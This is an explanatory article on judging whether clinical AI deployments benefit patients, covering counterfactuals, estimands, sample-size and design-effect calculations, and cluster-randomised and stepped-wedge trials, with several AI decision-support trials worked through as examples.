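# Judging whether an AI deployment helped when its effects are delayed and spread across many people

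## What it means for a deployment to have helped

An AI deployment is the use of an AI system in ordinary work, such as when a hospital switches on a program that reads patient records, a school gives its pupils a chatbot, or a firm gives its programmers a coding assistant. Developers mostly test such systems beforehand by checking how often they give the right answer. These tests don't measure whether a deployment made anyone better off. Judging that requires a comparison with what would have happened without the system, and enough time for the effects to show. Medicine has the most practice with questions of this kind, after decades of testing drugs and procedures, and has produced most of the trials of AI.

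### Four claims about one alert

Take Advance Alert Monitor, an alert for deteriorating patients that 19 US hospitals introduced in stages. Every hour the software computes risk scores from the electronic records of adults on general wards, and nurses working remotely review them. A manager who reports that such an alert "works" could mean any of four things:

1. The model predicts well: patients with high scores deteriorate more often than patients with low ones.
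2. Clinicians act better: they reach the right patients sooner, or treat them more appropriately.
3. Patients do better: fewer of them die or end up disabled.
4. The population is better off, counting everyone the deployment affects, including people the alert never flagged.

Each of these can be true while the next is false.

Evidence that a model predicts well usually comes from old records. Researchers run the model on past patients' data and measure how well its scores separate those who deteriorated from those who did not. No clinician saw the output in these tests, so it could not have changed anyone's care, as Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review of nine studies of AI tools in live use. Good prediction may also fail to carry over to new hospitals. More than half of US hospitals deployed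 the Epic Sepsis Model to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all inpatients, according to Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

A model can also predict well without much changing what clinicians do. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) reviews 54 randomised trials, including two examples of this. In Denmark, Blomberg's team tested software that detected 85% of cardiac arrests from emergency calls. But dispatchers who got its alerts recognised arrests only about three percentage points more often than those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance, and they often disregarded the alerts. In a US trial covering 288,832 clinical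 interactions, Wright's team used software to find diagnoses missing from patients' records. It found far more of them than the comparison method did, but clinicians accepted 22% of its alerts, and later measures of care quality did not significantly improve.

Some tools improve the work with no visible gain for patients. Seol's team gave doctors software for reviewing the charts of children with asthma. Review time fell from 11.3 minutes to 3.5, but asthma attacks did not change significantly (though a trial of 184 patients could easily miss a modest change). *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* suggests why faster work may not help patients. AI readings of ECGs were associated with faster treatment in that study, but how much patients gain from the saved minutes depends on how crowded the department is and whether a laboratory is available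 for treating the blocked artery.

Whether a deployment helped can depend on which people are counted, as some invented figures show. Suppose an alert flags 10,000 patients a year and prevents three deaths per 1,000 of them, or 30 in all. Suppose also that the nurses who respond to it reach the other 40,000 patients a little later, causing one extra death per 1,000, or 40 in all. Researchers call such effects on other people spillovers. A study of only the flagged patients would leave out those 40 deaths and show a benefit, even though the alert led to 10 more deaths than it prevented.

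A better model may not lead to better outcomes. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) treats accuracy, decisions and patient outcomes as separate levels and does not assume that a gain on one causes a gain on another. Taj and colleagues conclude that benefit seems to depend as much on how alerts reach staff and who acts on them as on how well the model discriminates. A mediocre model whose alerts a nurse follows up by telephone may well help patients more than an excellent model whose alerts appear on a screen that nobody reads.

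### What would have happened otherwise

Escobar's team evaluated Advance Alert Monitor by comparing patients whose scores triggered an alert with similar patients in hospitals that had not yet switched it on. Patients in the hospitals with the alert were 16% less likely to die within 30 days (risk ratio 0.84), and the team estimated that this avoided 3.0 deaths per 1,000 eligible patients.

The hospitals still waiting for the alert stood in for the *counterfactual*: what would have happened to the same people over the same period without the system. Nobody can observe it directly. A patient who set off an alert and lived might have lived anyway. In symbols, let Yᵢ(1) be the outcome for person *i* with the system and Yᵢ(0) the outcome without it. The effect on that person is Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0), and researchers only ever see one of the two terms. By comparing groups they can still estimate the *average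 effect* across N people:

average effect = (1/N) × Σ [Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)]

An average can hide large effects on individuals. A system that saves 50 people and kills 50 others has an average effect on deaths of zero. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, call the general problem "distributional concealment". They would judge AI systems by the change in what a person is able to do, computed as ability after using the system minus a baseline. The baseline can be the person's ability at the start or their unassisted ability at the later date. Neither is quite the counterfactual. A pupil learns a lot in a year without any chatbot, so comparing with last year credits the chatbot with the effects of ordinary schooling. And if the chatbot has made the pupil's unassisted work worse, comparing with that work makes the chatbot look better than it is.

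A study therefore has to specify its *estimand*, the exact quantity it sets out to estimate, including which effect, on whom, over what time, and compared with what. For the alert, one estimand is the difference in deaths within 30 days between having the alert and having usual care, among ward patients whose scores crossed the threshold. The answer may change if the period is a year instead, or if all patients are counted and not just those flagged. Taj and colleagues refused to pool two studies that both reported fewer deaths from sepsis with an AI alert. One compared patients according to what clinicians did after the alert fired. The other compared deaths after the system was installed with a statistical projection of deaths without it. The first concerned the effect of responding promptly to an alert and the second the effect of installing one, so an average of the two results would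 describe neither effect.

The estimand also specifies an outcome. A *process measure* tracks what people did, such as how quickly antibiotics arrived or whether the notes were correct. A *final outcome* is a result people care about for its own sake, such as survival, disability, lasting knowledge or income. *Surrogate outcomes* are early measures that researchers use to predict effects on final ones. Evaluators have an understandable reason to prefer process measures. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains that a change is easier to attribute to the AI when the measure is closely tied to the AI's use, while mortality matters more to patients but has many other causes.

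### Randomisation and confidence intervals

Escobar's team did not randomise which hospitals got the system first. Hospitals that adopt early might have better staff, or death rates that were already falling. Statistical adjustment can account for measured differences, but randomisation also deals with unmeasured ones. If a coin toss decides who gets the system, sicker patients, better nurses and unrecorded factors tend to spread evenly across the two groups, so the group without the system shows roughly what would have happened to the other group without it.

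Random assignment makes the groups only roughly alike, because they can still differ by chance, especially when they are small. A confidence interval shows how much uncertainty this leaves in the result. If researchers repeated a trial many times and computed a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Less formally, the interval is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in which clinical officers in 16 Kenyan facilities were randomly assigned to work with or without a large language model. The adjusted odds ratio for treatment failure within 14 days was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08, where a value below 1 favours the AI. About 20 in 1,000 patients in the control group had a treatment failure, so the interval runs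 from roughly nine fewer failures per 1,000 patients to roughly two more. The data are consistent with both a worthwhile benefit and no effect, so "no significant difference" should not be read as "no difference".

The confidence interval accounts only for chance. For Advance Alert Monitor it ran from 0.78 to 0.90, well below 1. But if the early hospitals were improving for other reasons, the estimate was biased, and including more patients would have narrowed the interval without removing the bias.

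A randomised trial can still mislead if its outcome is badly chosen. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the example of a trial in which AI-written summaries reduce the time doctors spend on documentation. This shows a gain in efficiency, but separate measures are needed to tell whether the summaries omit something that matters to the patient's later care. The result is also specific to the combination of model, clinicians and workflow in the trial, so a benefit with specialists checking the output is no evidence for using the model alone.

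### Delay and diffusion

A *delayed effect* appears long after the use that caused it. A *diffuse effect* consists of small changes across many people, so that nobody can trace any single case to the system. The two often occur together, but they are independent of each other:

| | Concentrated | Diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt** | A dosing program recommends ten times the right dose, and the patient collapses within the hour. | A triage tool adds a few minutes to every emergency visit, and slightly more patients get worse that day. |
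| **Delayed** | An image reader passes over a visible tumour, and the patient learns of the cancer two years later. | A prescribing aid reduces antibiotic use across thousands of clinics, and over the years fewer infections resist treatment. |

*The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (Rokach, 2026) describes a registered trial similar to the antibiotic example, which tests an AI-enabled stethoscope for children with respiratory infections. The main goal is to reduce unnecessary prescriptions, which researchers can count among the enrolled children. A further hoped-for benefit is less antimicrobial resistance, but this benefit would build up slowly, and partly in people who were never examined with the stethoscope.

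By the time a delayed outcome appears, the study may have closed, the patients may have moved, and the hospital may be using different software. *ESR Essentials*, guidance for radiologists, notes that figures on interval cancers, which surface between screening rounds, can take years to collect. The 54 trials that Ceccarelli and colleagues review followed people for between two weeks and 12 months, so an effect that takes two years to appear would not show up in any of them. Even so, a delayed effect can leave evidence, such as a tumour visible on an archived scan.

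When a deployment's effects are spread across many people, individual cases can't be traced to it, even after the delayed effects have appeared. The emergency department in the table may know that it had more deaths than expected, but no inquiry into an individual death will find that the triage tool caused it. This limits what regulators can learn from incident reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found adverse-event reports for 36 of 691 AI devices on the US market, and 458 of the 489 reported events were malfunctions. Somebody has to connect an event with a device before reporting it, so the absence of reports for the other 655 devices is very weak evidence about diffuse harm.

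The effects on one person can also be spread across many interactions. Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027) argue in *CIRCLE* that the psychological harms linked to over-reliance on chatbots come from the accumulated pattern of interaction rather than any single output. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) therefore want evaluators to complement laboratory-style tests with something like epidemiology, following many users in many settings over time.

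Effects too small for anyone to notice can still be large in total. Suppose a system causes one extra bad outcome per 10,000 uses. A doctor who uses it 20 times a day, 250 days a year, will meet one extra case every two years, and it will look like all the others. Over 100 million uses the same rate gives 100,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 10,000 extra bad outcomes. (The sum works equally well for benefits.)

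An ordinary trial would not notice either. If 2% of people have the bad outcome anyway, the standard formula for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, gives

n ≈ 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.0001² ≈ 31 million people in each group.

Effects on rare outcomes are easier to detect. If the system doubles a risk of 1 in 10,000, about 235,000 people per group would be enough to detect the change, but the median AI trial in Rokach's count has 193 participants in total.

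### How many evaluations measure final outcomes

Recent reviews give very different figures for how often medical AI is evaluated on patient outcomes, mostly because they count different things. Abulibdeh and colleagues examined all 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by December 5, 2025. They could link 34 (2.5%) to a registered trial, and three (0.2%) to a trial whose primary endpoint was patient-centred, such as survival, major illness or daily functioning. The 0.2% is a share of devices, nearly all of which had no linked trial. Among the 34 trials, 9% had a patient-centred primary endpoint and 82% measured diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate. They found trials through links in the regulator's summaries and an automated literature search, so they probably missed some. But Lin and colleagues, who read the regulator's summaries for an earlier sample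 of 691 devices, also found patient outcomes for only three.

Randomised trials do somewhat better. *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* summarises a review of 86 such trials by Han's team. The primary endpoint was diagnostic performance in 54%, care management in 21%, patient behaviour and symptoms in 17%, and clinical decision-making in 8%. Patient behaviour and symptoms are the closest of these to final outcomes. The choice of endpoint affects what a headline success rate means. Ceccarelli and colleagues classify 74% of their 54 trials as positive, but they judge each trial by its own primary endpoint, so a trial showing that software finds more polyps counts the same as one showing that it prevents deaths.

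Reviews of particular fields are less encouraging. Four of the nine studies in Taj and colleagues' review reported lower mortality, but three of those four were not randomised. In the only randomised trial with mortality as its primary endpoint, the benefit was concentrated in a high-risk subgroup. Jain and colleagues found ten studies of AI decision support in primary care, including two trials that measured outcomes that matter to patients. Neither trial demonstrated a benefit, and one measure of physical function favoured usual care. None of the 20 studies in *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* measured patients' health, although three had enrolled between 5,740 and 30,405 people and could have followed them up.

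Few studies of language models in clinical medicine are randomised trials using real patient data. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) identified 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 1,048 used real patient data, and 19 of those were prospective randomised trials. More evidence is coming. Rokach counts 8,532 registered studies of clinical AI, 30.5% of them randomised. But 38% are still validating models on old data, and another 21% run the software silently, without letting it affect care. Studies of these two kinds can show only that a model predicts well.

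Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, want medical AI to make the same shift that medical researchers made in the 1990s, from laboratory measurements to results such as fewer cardiovascular deaths. Medicine has only partly made that shift. *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a count in which 18% of randomised diabetes trials had a patient-important outcome as their primary measure.

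## Randomising clinicians, wards and hospitals

Most drug trials randomise individual patients. AI advice is harder to test this way because clinicians remember it. A clinician who learns from the software that a child's fast breathing may mean pneumonia will still know it when the next child with fast breathing is in the comparison group. Researchers call it *contamination* when people in the comparison group get part of what the trial is testing. It usually makes the two groups' outcomes more alike, which hides part of the effect.

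Trials can limit contamination by assigning whole groups to have the system or not, such as all the patients of one clinician, everyone on a ward, or everyone in a hospital. These are *cluster-randomised trials*. Advice leaks less between hospitals than between colleagues in one building, which is a reason to randomise large groups. But there are fewer large groups to randomise. A network of 16 clinics and 103 clinicians offers 103 coin tosses if researchers randomise the clinicians, and only 16 if they randomise the clinics. (Some health systems want every group to get the system eventually, and randomise the order instead.)

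### What grouping costs

Patients in the same group tend to have similar outcomes. They may live near each other, and they see the same clinician, who may be unusually careful or rushed. So a hundred patients of one clinician provide less information about an AI system than a hundred patients of a hundred clinicians. How much less depends on the *intracluster correlation*, ρ, which is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between groups rather than within them. It ranges from 0, when patients of the same clinician are no more alike than patients of different clinicians, to 1, when they all have the same outcome and following a second patient adds no information.

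The *design effect* turns this into a number of patients. With m patients in each group,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

A cluster trial needs this many times the patients of a trial that randomises people one by one. For the simpler kind of trial there is a rule of thumb. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two rates whose average is p, each arm of the trial (those with the system, and those without) needs

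n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

This is the standard formula used earlier, with 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² rounded up to 16.

Suppose a system lowers the rate of treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5%. Then p is 0.0175 and d is 0.005, so

n ≈ 16 × 0.0175 × 0.9825 ÷ 0.005² ≈ 11,000 patients per arm.

If the trial randomises clinicians who see 91 patients each, and ρ is 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 90 × 0.01 = 1.9. Even this small correlation nearly doubles the size of the trial, to about 21,000 patients, or 230 clinicians, in each arm.

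Recruiting more patients from the same clinicians adds less and less information. In this example, 91 patients from one clinician provide as much information as 48 independent patients, and 500 provide as much as 83. The limit for each clinician is 1/ρ, or 100 independent patients, however long the trial runs.

Planners usually have to guess ρ, and past trials give them only a rough idea. *Determining the sample size for a cluster-randomised trial using knowledge elicitation* lists earlier estimates, mostly from stroke and continence care, that range from 0.00 to 0.37. The highest is very imprecise because it comes from 34 patients in six groups. But even a modest difference in ρ matters, since with 91 patients per group the design effect is 1.9 if ρ is 0.01 and 5.5 if ρ is 0.05.

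### A language model in Kenyan primary care

Agweyu's team ran the Kenyan trial of a large language model at Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, and reported it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomised 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. Fifty-two worked with AI Consult, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o (since overtaken by newer models) to read their notes as they typed. It showed green for no issues, yellow for minor issues or red for critical concerns, along with suggestions the officers could ignore. The other 51 used the same record system with AI Consult switched off. The language model cost about four US cents per patient.

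Researchers telephoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment failure meant coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or having a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. A panel of family physicians decided which cases counted. Neither the panel nor the callers knew which officers had the AI. Among the 9,347 patients analysed, treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 in the AI arm (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the comparison arm (2.0%). The odds ratio of 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) mentioned earlier is adjusted for clinician and clinic.

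The officers' records did improve. The panel reviewed 2,000 consultations, and the odds that it rated the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with the AI. The odds were 71% higher for the treatment plan and 68% higher for the completeness of the notes. However, the panel judged what officers had written down, and officers could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so some of the gain may be better writing rather than better care. The trial found no clear differences in the use of antibiotics for fever, in antimalarial prescribing, or in the management of high blood pressure and child malnutrition. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, which was more than the model cost to run.

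The panel examined 1,000 red alerts, the most serious warnings, and rated the AI's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the panel considered 72% of these decisions unjustified. So the trial estimates the effect of offering the AI to officers, which may be much smaller than the effect of following its advice.

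Randomising clinicians did not prevent all contamination. Some 306 patients saw officers from both arms, and a configuration error briefly gave some officers in the comparison arm access to the AI. Officers in the same building could also discuss cases. Agweyu's team expected any remaining contamination to shrink the measured difference.

### How the crude and adjusted results can disagree

The failure rate was slightly higher with the AI, giving a crude odds ratio of 1.08, but the adjusted ratio of 0.77 favours the AI. The two can fall on opposite sides of 1 because the arms drew different proportions of their patients from each clinic. The analysis included 1,088 patients with the AI and 401 without it at the Zimmerman clinic, 90 and 585 at Pipeline, and 329 and 24 at Kawangware. Splits like these are unsurprising when a clinic has six or seven officers and the AI is assigned to them at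 random.

The table uses the real patient numbers from two of the clinics, but the failure rates are invented. In this example, failures are four times as common at Zimmerman as at Pipeline, and the AI prevents a quarter of them at both clinics.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Zimmerman** | 16 of 401 (4%) | 33 of 1,088 (3%) |
| **Pipeline** | 6 of 585 (1%) | 1 of 90 (0.75%) |
| **Both clinics** | 22 of 986 (2.2%) | 33 of 1,178 (2.8%) |

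The AI helps at each clinic but looks harmful overall, because 92% of the patients in the AI arm attend the clinic where treatment fails more often. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The counts are rounded to whole patients.

The adjusted result is the better guide here, and it was the trial's main analysis, not one added later to rescue the finding. It depends somewhat on which variables the model includes. Adding patients' age, sex and diagnosis, among others, moved the odds ratio to 0.72 (0.50 to 1.03). Agweyu's team also report that the estimates favoured the AI in 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the separate estimates are very noisy, with about 12 failures per clinic, and the statistical model pulled each of them towards the overall average.

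### What "no significant difference" leaves open

The trial's planners wanted to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. The confidence interval makes an effect that large unlikely, but a reduction of a quarter fits the data well. In a separate Bayesian model, the estimated effect was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

A fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would be worth having at four cents a patient, but detecting it would take 21,000 patients per arm on the assumptions above, over four times as many as the trial had. Running the trial for longer would not have been enough. It would also have needed many more clinicians, because with ρ at 0.01, 52 clinicians can never provide more information than 5,200 independent patients, less than half of the 11,000 needed.

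The trial was even less informative about serious harm. Fourteen patients in the AI arm died or went into hospital, against 17 in the comparison arm. The odds ratio was again 0.77, but the interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the AI could have prevented most of these events or nearly doubled them. Simulations for the trial's organisers suggested that detecting modest differences in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

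The reviewers attributed none of the serious events to the AI. When none of n people has an event, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n, a rule of thumb for the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. For 4,693 patients, that is about one in 1,600. A harm that affected one patient in 2,000 might easily not have appeared in the trial, yet it would occur about 500 times in a million consultations. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers would recognise a harm caused by the AI, which they could not do if the harm was diffuse.

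The trial report describes the AI as safe in its summary, but in its discussion it warns against reading the similar results in the two arms as proof of equal safety. Showing that the AI was no more dangerous than usual care would have required a *non-inferiority* test, in which researchers set in advance the largest increase in harm they would tolerate and then check whether the data rule out a larger one.

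### Stroke care in 77 Chinese hospitals

The GOLDEN BRIDGE II trial did find a difference in patients' health. *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality* (Zhang, Ding and Jing, 2026) reports that 38 hospitals in China used AI software that analysed brain scans, classified the cause of each stroke and recommended evidence-based treatments. Another 39 hospitals continued with usual care. The trial enrolled 21,603 people with ischaemic stroke, which is caused by a blocked artery. Within three months, 2.9% of patients in the AI hospitals had a new vascular event (another stroke, a heart attack or a vascular death), compared with 3.9% in the usual-care hospitals. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly events accumulate in the two groups, was 0.74, with a confidence interval from 0.58 to 0.93. By 12 months the rates were 4.0% and 5.5%, so the difference had grown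 from about 10 patients per 1,000 to 15.

Randomising hospitals instead of patients widened the confidence interval. If patients had been randomised individually, the same 736 events would have given an interval of roughly 0.64 to 0.86. The published interval implies a design effect of about 2.6, which, with 281 patients per hospital, corresponds to a ρ of only 0.006.

Clustering may also explain why one of the trial's results disappeared. NeuroNews' *AI-based clinical decision support system reduces new vascular events and mortality* (2025) covered a conference presentation at which the investigators announced that 2.0% of patients in the AI hospitals had died by six months, against 2.3% in the others. The hazard ratio was 0.78, with a p value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the system had no effect) of 0.007. But Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference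 in deaths, and they give no reason for the change in their abstract. If one treats all 21,603 patients as independent, a hazard ratio of 0.78 and about 460 deaths give a p value of almost exactly 0.007. A design effect of 2.6 would raise it to about 0.10.

Zhang and colleagues also found no significant difference in disability, but an earlier conference report is somewhat concerning. According to NeurologyLive, 11.8% of patients in the AI hospitals were disabled or dead at three months, against 9.6% in the others. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.24 (0.97 to 1.59), so the data were compatible with no effect or a substantial increase in disability, but hardly with a worthwhile reduction. The unadjusted difference of 22 per 1,000 was twice the difference in vascular events.

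This could be chance. In many cluster trials, staff know their group's assignment before they enrol patients, which could also explain the result. If the AI hospitals enrolled people with more severe strokes, their patients would have ended up more disabled whatever the software did. BMJ Group notes that differences between the hospitals in care patterns and later outpatient care may also have affected the results. Physicians in the AI hospitals also received training in the system, so the trial tested the software and the training together.

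### An early warning score built on nurses' records

Nurses often notice that a patient is getting worse before the vital signs show it, and they check on the patient and write notes more often. The CONCERN Early Warning System uses these patterns in nurses' records to predict which patients will deteriorate. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) randomised 74 wards and intensive care units in four US hospitals. In half of them, the electronic record showed each patient's risk as green, yellow or red to all the nurses and doctors responsible. It would be hard to switch on a shared display like this for some patients on a ward and not others.

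The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reported that the tool reduced the risk of death by over 35%, based on an adjusted hazard ratio of 0.644 (0.532 to 0.778). There were 181 deaths in 33,024 stays with the score (0.55%) and 265 in 27,869 without it (0.95%), a difference of four deaths per 1,000 stays, or one for every 250. That would still be an excellent result for software that reads existing records.

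However, the headline figure leaves out some deaths. The analysis followed each patient only until the first of several events: death, cardiac arrest, sepsis, an unplanned transfer to intensive care, or discharge. Someone who moved to intensive care and died there counted as a transfer. About 2,100 patients in each group had an arrest, sepsis or a transfer first, and any later deaths among these very sick people were not counted.

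This matters because CONCERN increased transfers. There were 505 with the score and 377 without, a 25% higher risk after adjustment. Some deaths may have been left out of the count because the patient reached intensive care first. That probably doesn't explain the whole result. At the usual-care death rate, the CONCERN units would have had 314 deaths, 133 more than they did, while the adjusted figures imply about 100 extra transfers. Even if all 100 of those patients had died, the CONCERN units would still have had a lower death rate than usual care. But a comparison of all in-hospital deaths would be more convincing, and the preprint's main results don't include one.

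The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, listed unplanned transfers among the negative outcomes the system should reduce, but transfers increased. Rossetti and colleagues interpret the increase as a sign that staff acted earlier. That is plausible, especially as sepsis fell slightly, but they reached this interpretation after seeing the results.

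Patients can also cross between groups when wards are randomised. In the CONCERN trial, patients moved between units with and without the score, and the researchers assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. Randomisation also put 12 intensive care units in the usual-care group and nine in the CONCERN group, which the analysis had to adjust for. The published confidence interval is about as narrow as it would be if patients had been randomised individually, even though whole units were randomised and the average unit had over 800 stays. Rossetti and colleagues accounted for clustering, so the interval may be right, but only if death rates hardly varied between similar units. The true uncertainty is probably larger than the interval suggests.

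### Randomising patients who share a doctor

Contamination is less of a problem for some tools. A doctor who is warned that one patient's heart tracing (electrocardiogram, or ECG) looks dangerous learns little about the next patient's. Lin, Liu, Tsai and colleagues therefore randomised 15,965 individual patients, under the care of 39 doctors in Taiwan, in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024). For half of the patients, software used the ECG to estimate the risk of death and warned the doctor if it was high. The warnings arrived within minutes, according to the American Heart Association's *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?* (2023).

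Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group died, against 4.3% in the comparison group, or seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The hazard ratio was 0.83 (0.70 to 0.99). The software classed about a tenth of patients as high-risk, and the benefit appeared mainly among them, with a hazard ratio of 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90). One would expect this pattern if the warnings were responsible, since doctors received them only for high-risk patients. Cardiac deaths among high-risk patients were also much lower in the alert group, at 0.2% against 2.4%, but this result is probably based on about 20 deaths and its interval is very wide. Thirteen of the authors may benefit financially if the technology is used outside Taiwan's military hospitals.

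When each doctor treats patients in both groups, differences between doctors largely cancel out. If the trial had randomised the 39 doctors instead, and ρ had been 0.006 as in GOLDEN BRIDGE II, it would have needed around 55,000 patients to be as precise. With the number of patients it had, the result would not have been statistically significant.

The drawback is that the doctors' experience of the alerts could still affect how they treated the comparison group. This contamination can exaggerate an effect as well as hide it. Doctors who get used to warnings may relax about patients who don't trigger one. High-risk patients in the comparison group never triggered a warning, so if doctors did relax, it would have harmed those patients and made the alerts look better than they were. There is no evidence that this happened in Taiwan, but randomising doctors would have avoided the possibility.

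### Why some trials found an effect

The four trials differ in many ways besides the software.

| Trial | Randomised | Main outcome | Without AI | With AI | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan clinics | 103 clinicians | Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.0% | 2.2% | 196 |
| GOLDEN BRIDGE II | 77 hospitals | New vascular event within 3 months | 3.9% | 2.9% | 736 |
| CONCERN | 74 hospital units | Death in hospital, if the first event | 0.95% | 0.55% | 446 |
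| AI-ECG alert | 15,965 patients | Death within 90 days | 4.3% | 3.6% | about 630 |

One explanation is the number of events, which limits a trial's precision more than the number of patients does. The Kenyan trial had by far the fewest events. GOLDEN BRIDGE II had enough because its planners chose a sample size that would produce them. In *Rationale and design of the GOLDEN BRIDGE II*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) calculated that they needed 21,689 patients to detect a 26% reduction. The trial came within 100 patients of that number and found a 26% reduction.

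The kind of event matters as well. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, one of the Kenyan trial's authors, notes that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up on their own. Better reasoning by the clinician can't do much for someone who was going to recover anyway. Hospital patients with a recent stroke or an alarming ECG have more to gain. With so few events, the Kenyan trial could have missed a modest effect, but that doesn't show there was one.

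A second explanation is that the successful alerts led to a definite action. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* also tested ECG alerts on hospital patients. Its software was designed to detect hearts that pump out too little blood with each beat, and the natural next step was an ultrasound of the heart. But doctors ordered no more ultrasounds with the alerts than without (17.1% of patients against 17.3%), and deaths did not differ either (4.3% against 4.5%).

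Alerts do seem to speed up treatment when the next step is obvious. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes a trial with 43,234 patients that used software to detect a type of heart attack needing urgent treatment to reopen an artery. Among emergency patients, the median time from arrival to treatment fell from 96 minutes to 82. The AI-ECG mortality trial fits this explanation less well. High-risk patients in the alert group received more intensive care, but Topol, in *When medical AI is lifesaving*, considers the trial's main limitation to be that it could not establish how the alerts reduced deaths, since the patients died of many different causes. In Kenya, AI Consult commented on almost any aspect of a consultation, so there was no single response for the clinics to organise.

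Follow-up was also much shorter in Kenya. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard a whoosh in an infant's heart. She credits AI Consult with helping her catch a possible congenital defect that she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. One case can't show the AI's average effect, and Njeri can only guess what she would have done without it. But if the AI does help in cases like this, a 14-day trial could easily miss the benefit, because an infant with an undetected heart defect may seem well for weeks and so not count as a treatment failure. In GOLDEN BRIDGE II, by contrast, about a third of the difference seen at 12 months appeared after the first three months.

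The quality of usual care is the hardest explanation to assess. Penda Health already audits its clinicians and gives them feedback, and Agweyu's team think this left less room for improvement than in a typical clinic. But usual care was good in the Chinese stroke trial too. Hospitals without the software carried out 89.8% of the recommended steps, and those with it carried out 91.4%. The software eliminated about a sixth of the omissions, yet new vascular events fell by about a quarter. Even if omitted steps caused every one of those events, we would expect a fall of only about a sixth. Perhaps the software helped in ways that the checklist doesn't measure, for instance by identifying the cause of a stroke more accurately. The true effect may also be smaller than 26%, which would be well within the confidence interval.

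The four trials differ in country, illness and software, so comparing them can't separate these explanations. An experiment could test the second explanation directly by giving every ward the same alert and randomising which wards must send a nurse to the bedside within half an hour.

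## Randomising the order of a rollout: stepped-wedge trials

A health system that has decided to install an AI tool in all its hospitals may refuse to withhold it from half of them for a trial. But it can rarely install the tool everywhere on the same day, so some hospitals have to wait. A *stepped-wedge trial* randomises the order in which hospitals get the tool. Every group of hospitals starts with usual care, the groups switch to the tool one after another, and none switches back.

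The design looks like this with four groups and five periods. A dash means usual care, and each number is the count of periods since the group began using the system.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **Group B** | – | – | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Group C** | – | – | – | 1 | 2 |
| **Group D** | – | – | – | – | 1 |

The table shows two measures of time. *Calendar time* runs along the top and is the same for every group. *Exposure time*, the number in each cell, is the time since a group began using the system. Lee, Turner and Kenny (2024) point out in *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary* that the two measures match if all the users in a trial start together. In a stepped-wedge trial, groups start at different times, so their exposure times differ within the same calendar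 period. In period 4, for example, group A has used the system for three periods and group C for one.

The design fits the way organisations already introduce software. Trainers can visit a few sites at a time, and no site has to go without the system permanently. An ordinary cluster trial can also ensure this by giving the comparison groups the system at the end. Each group's later periods can also be compared with its earlier ones, so permanent differences between groups affect the estimate less.

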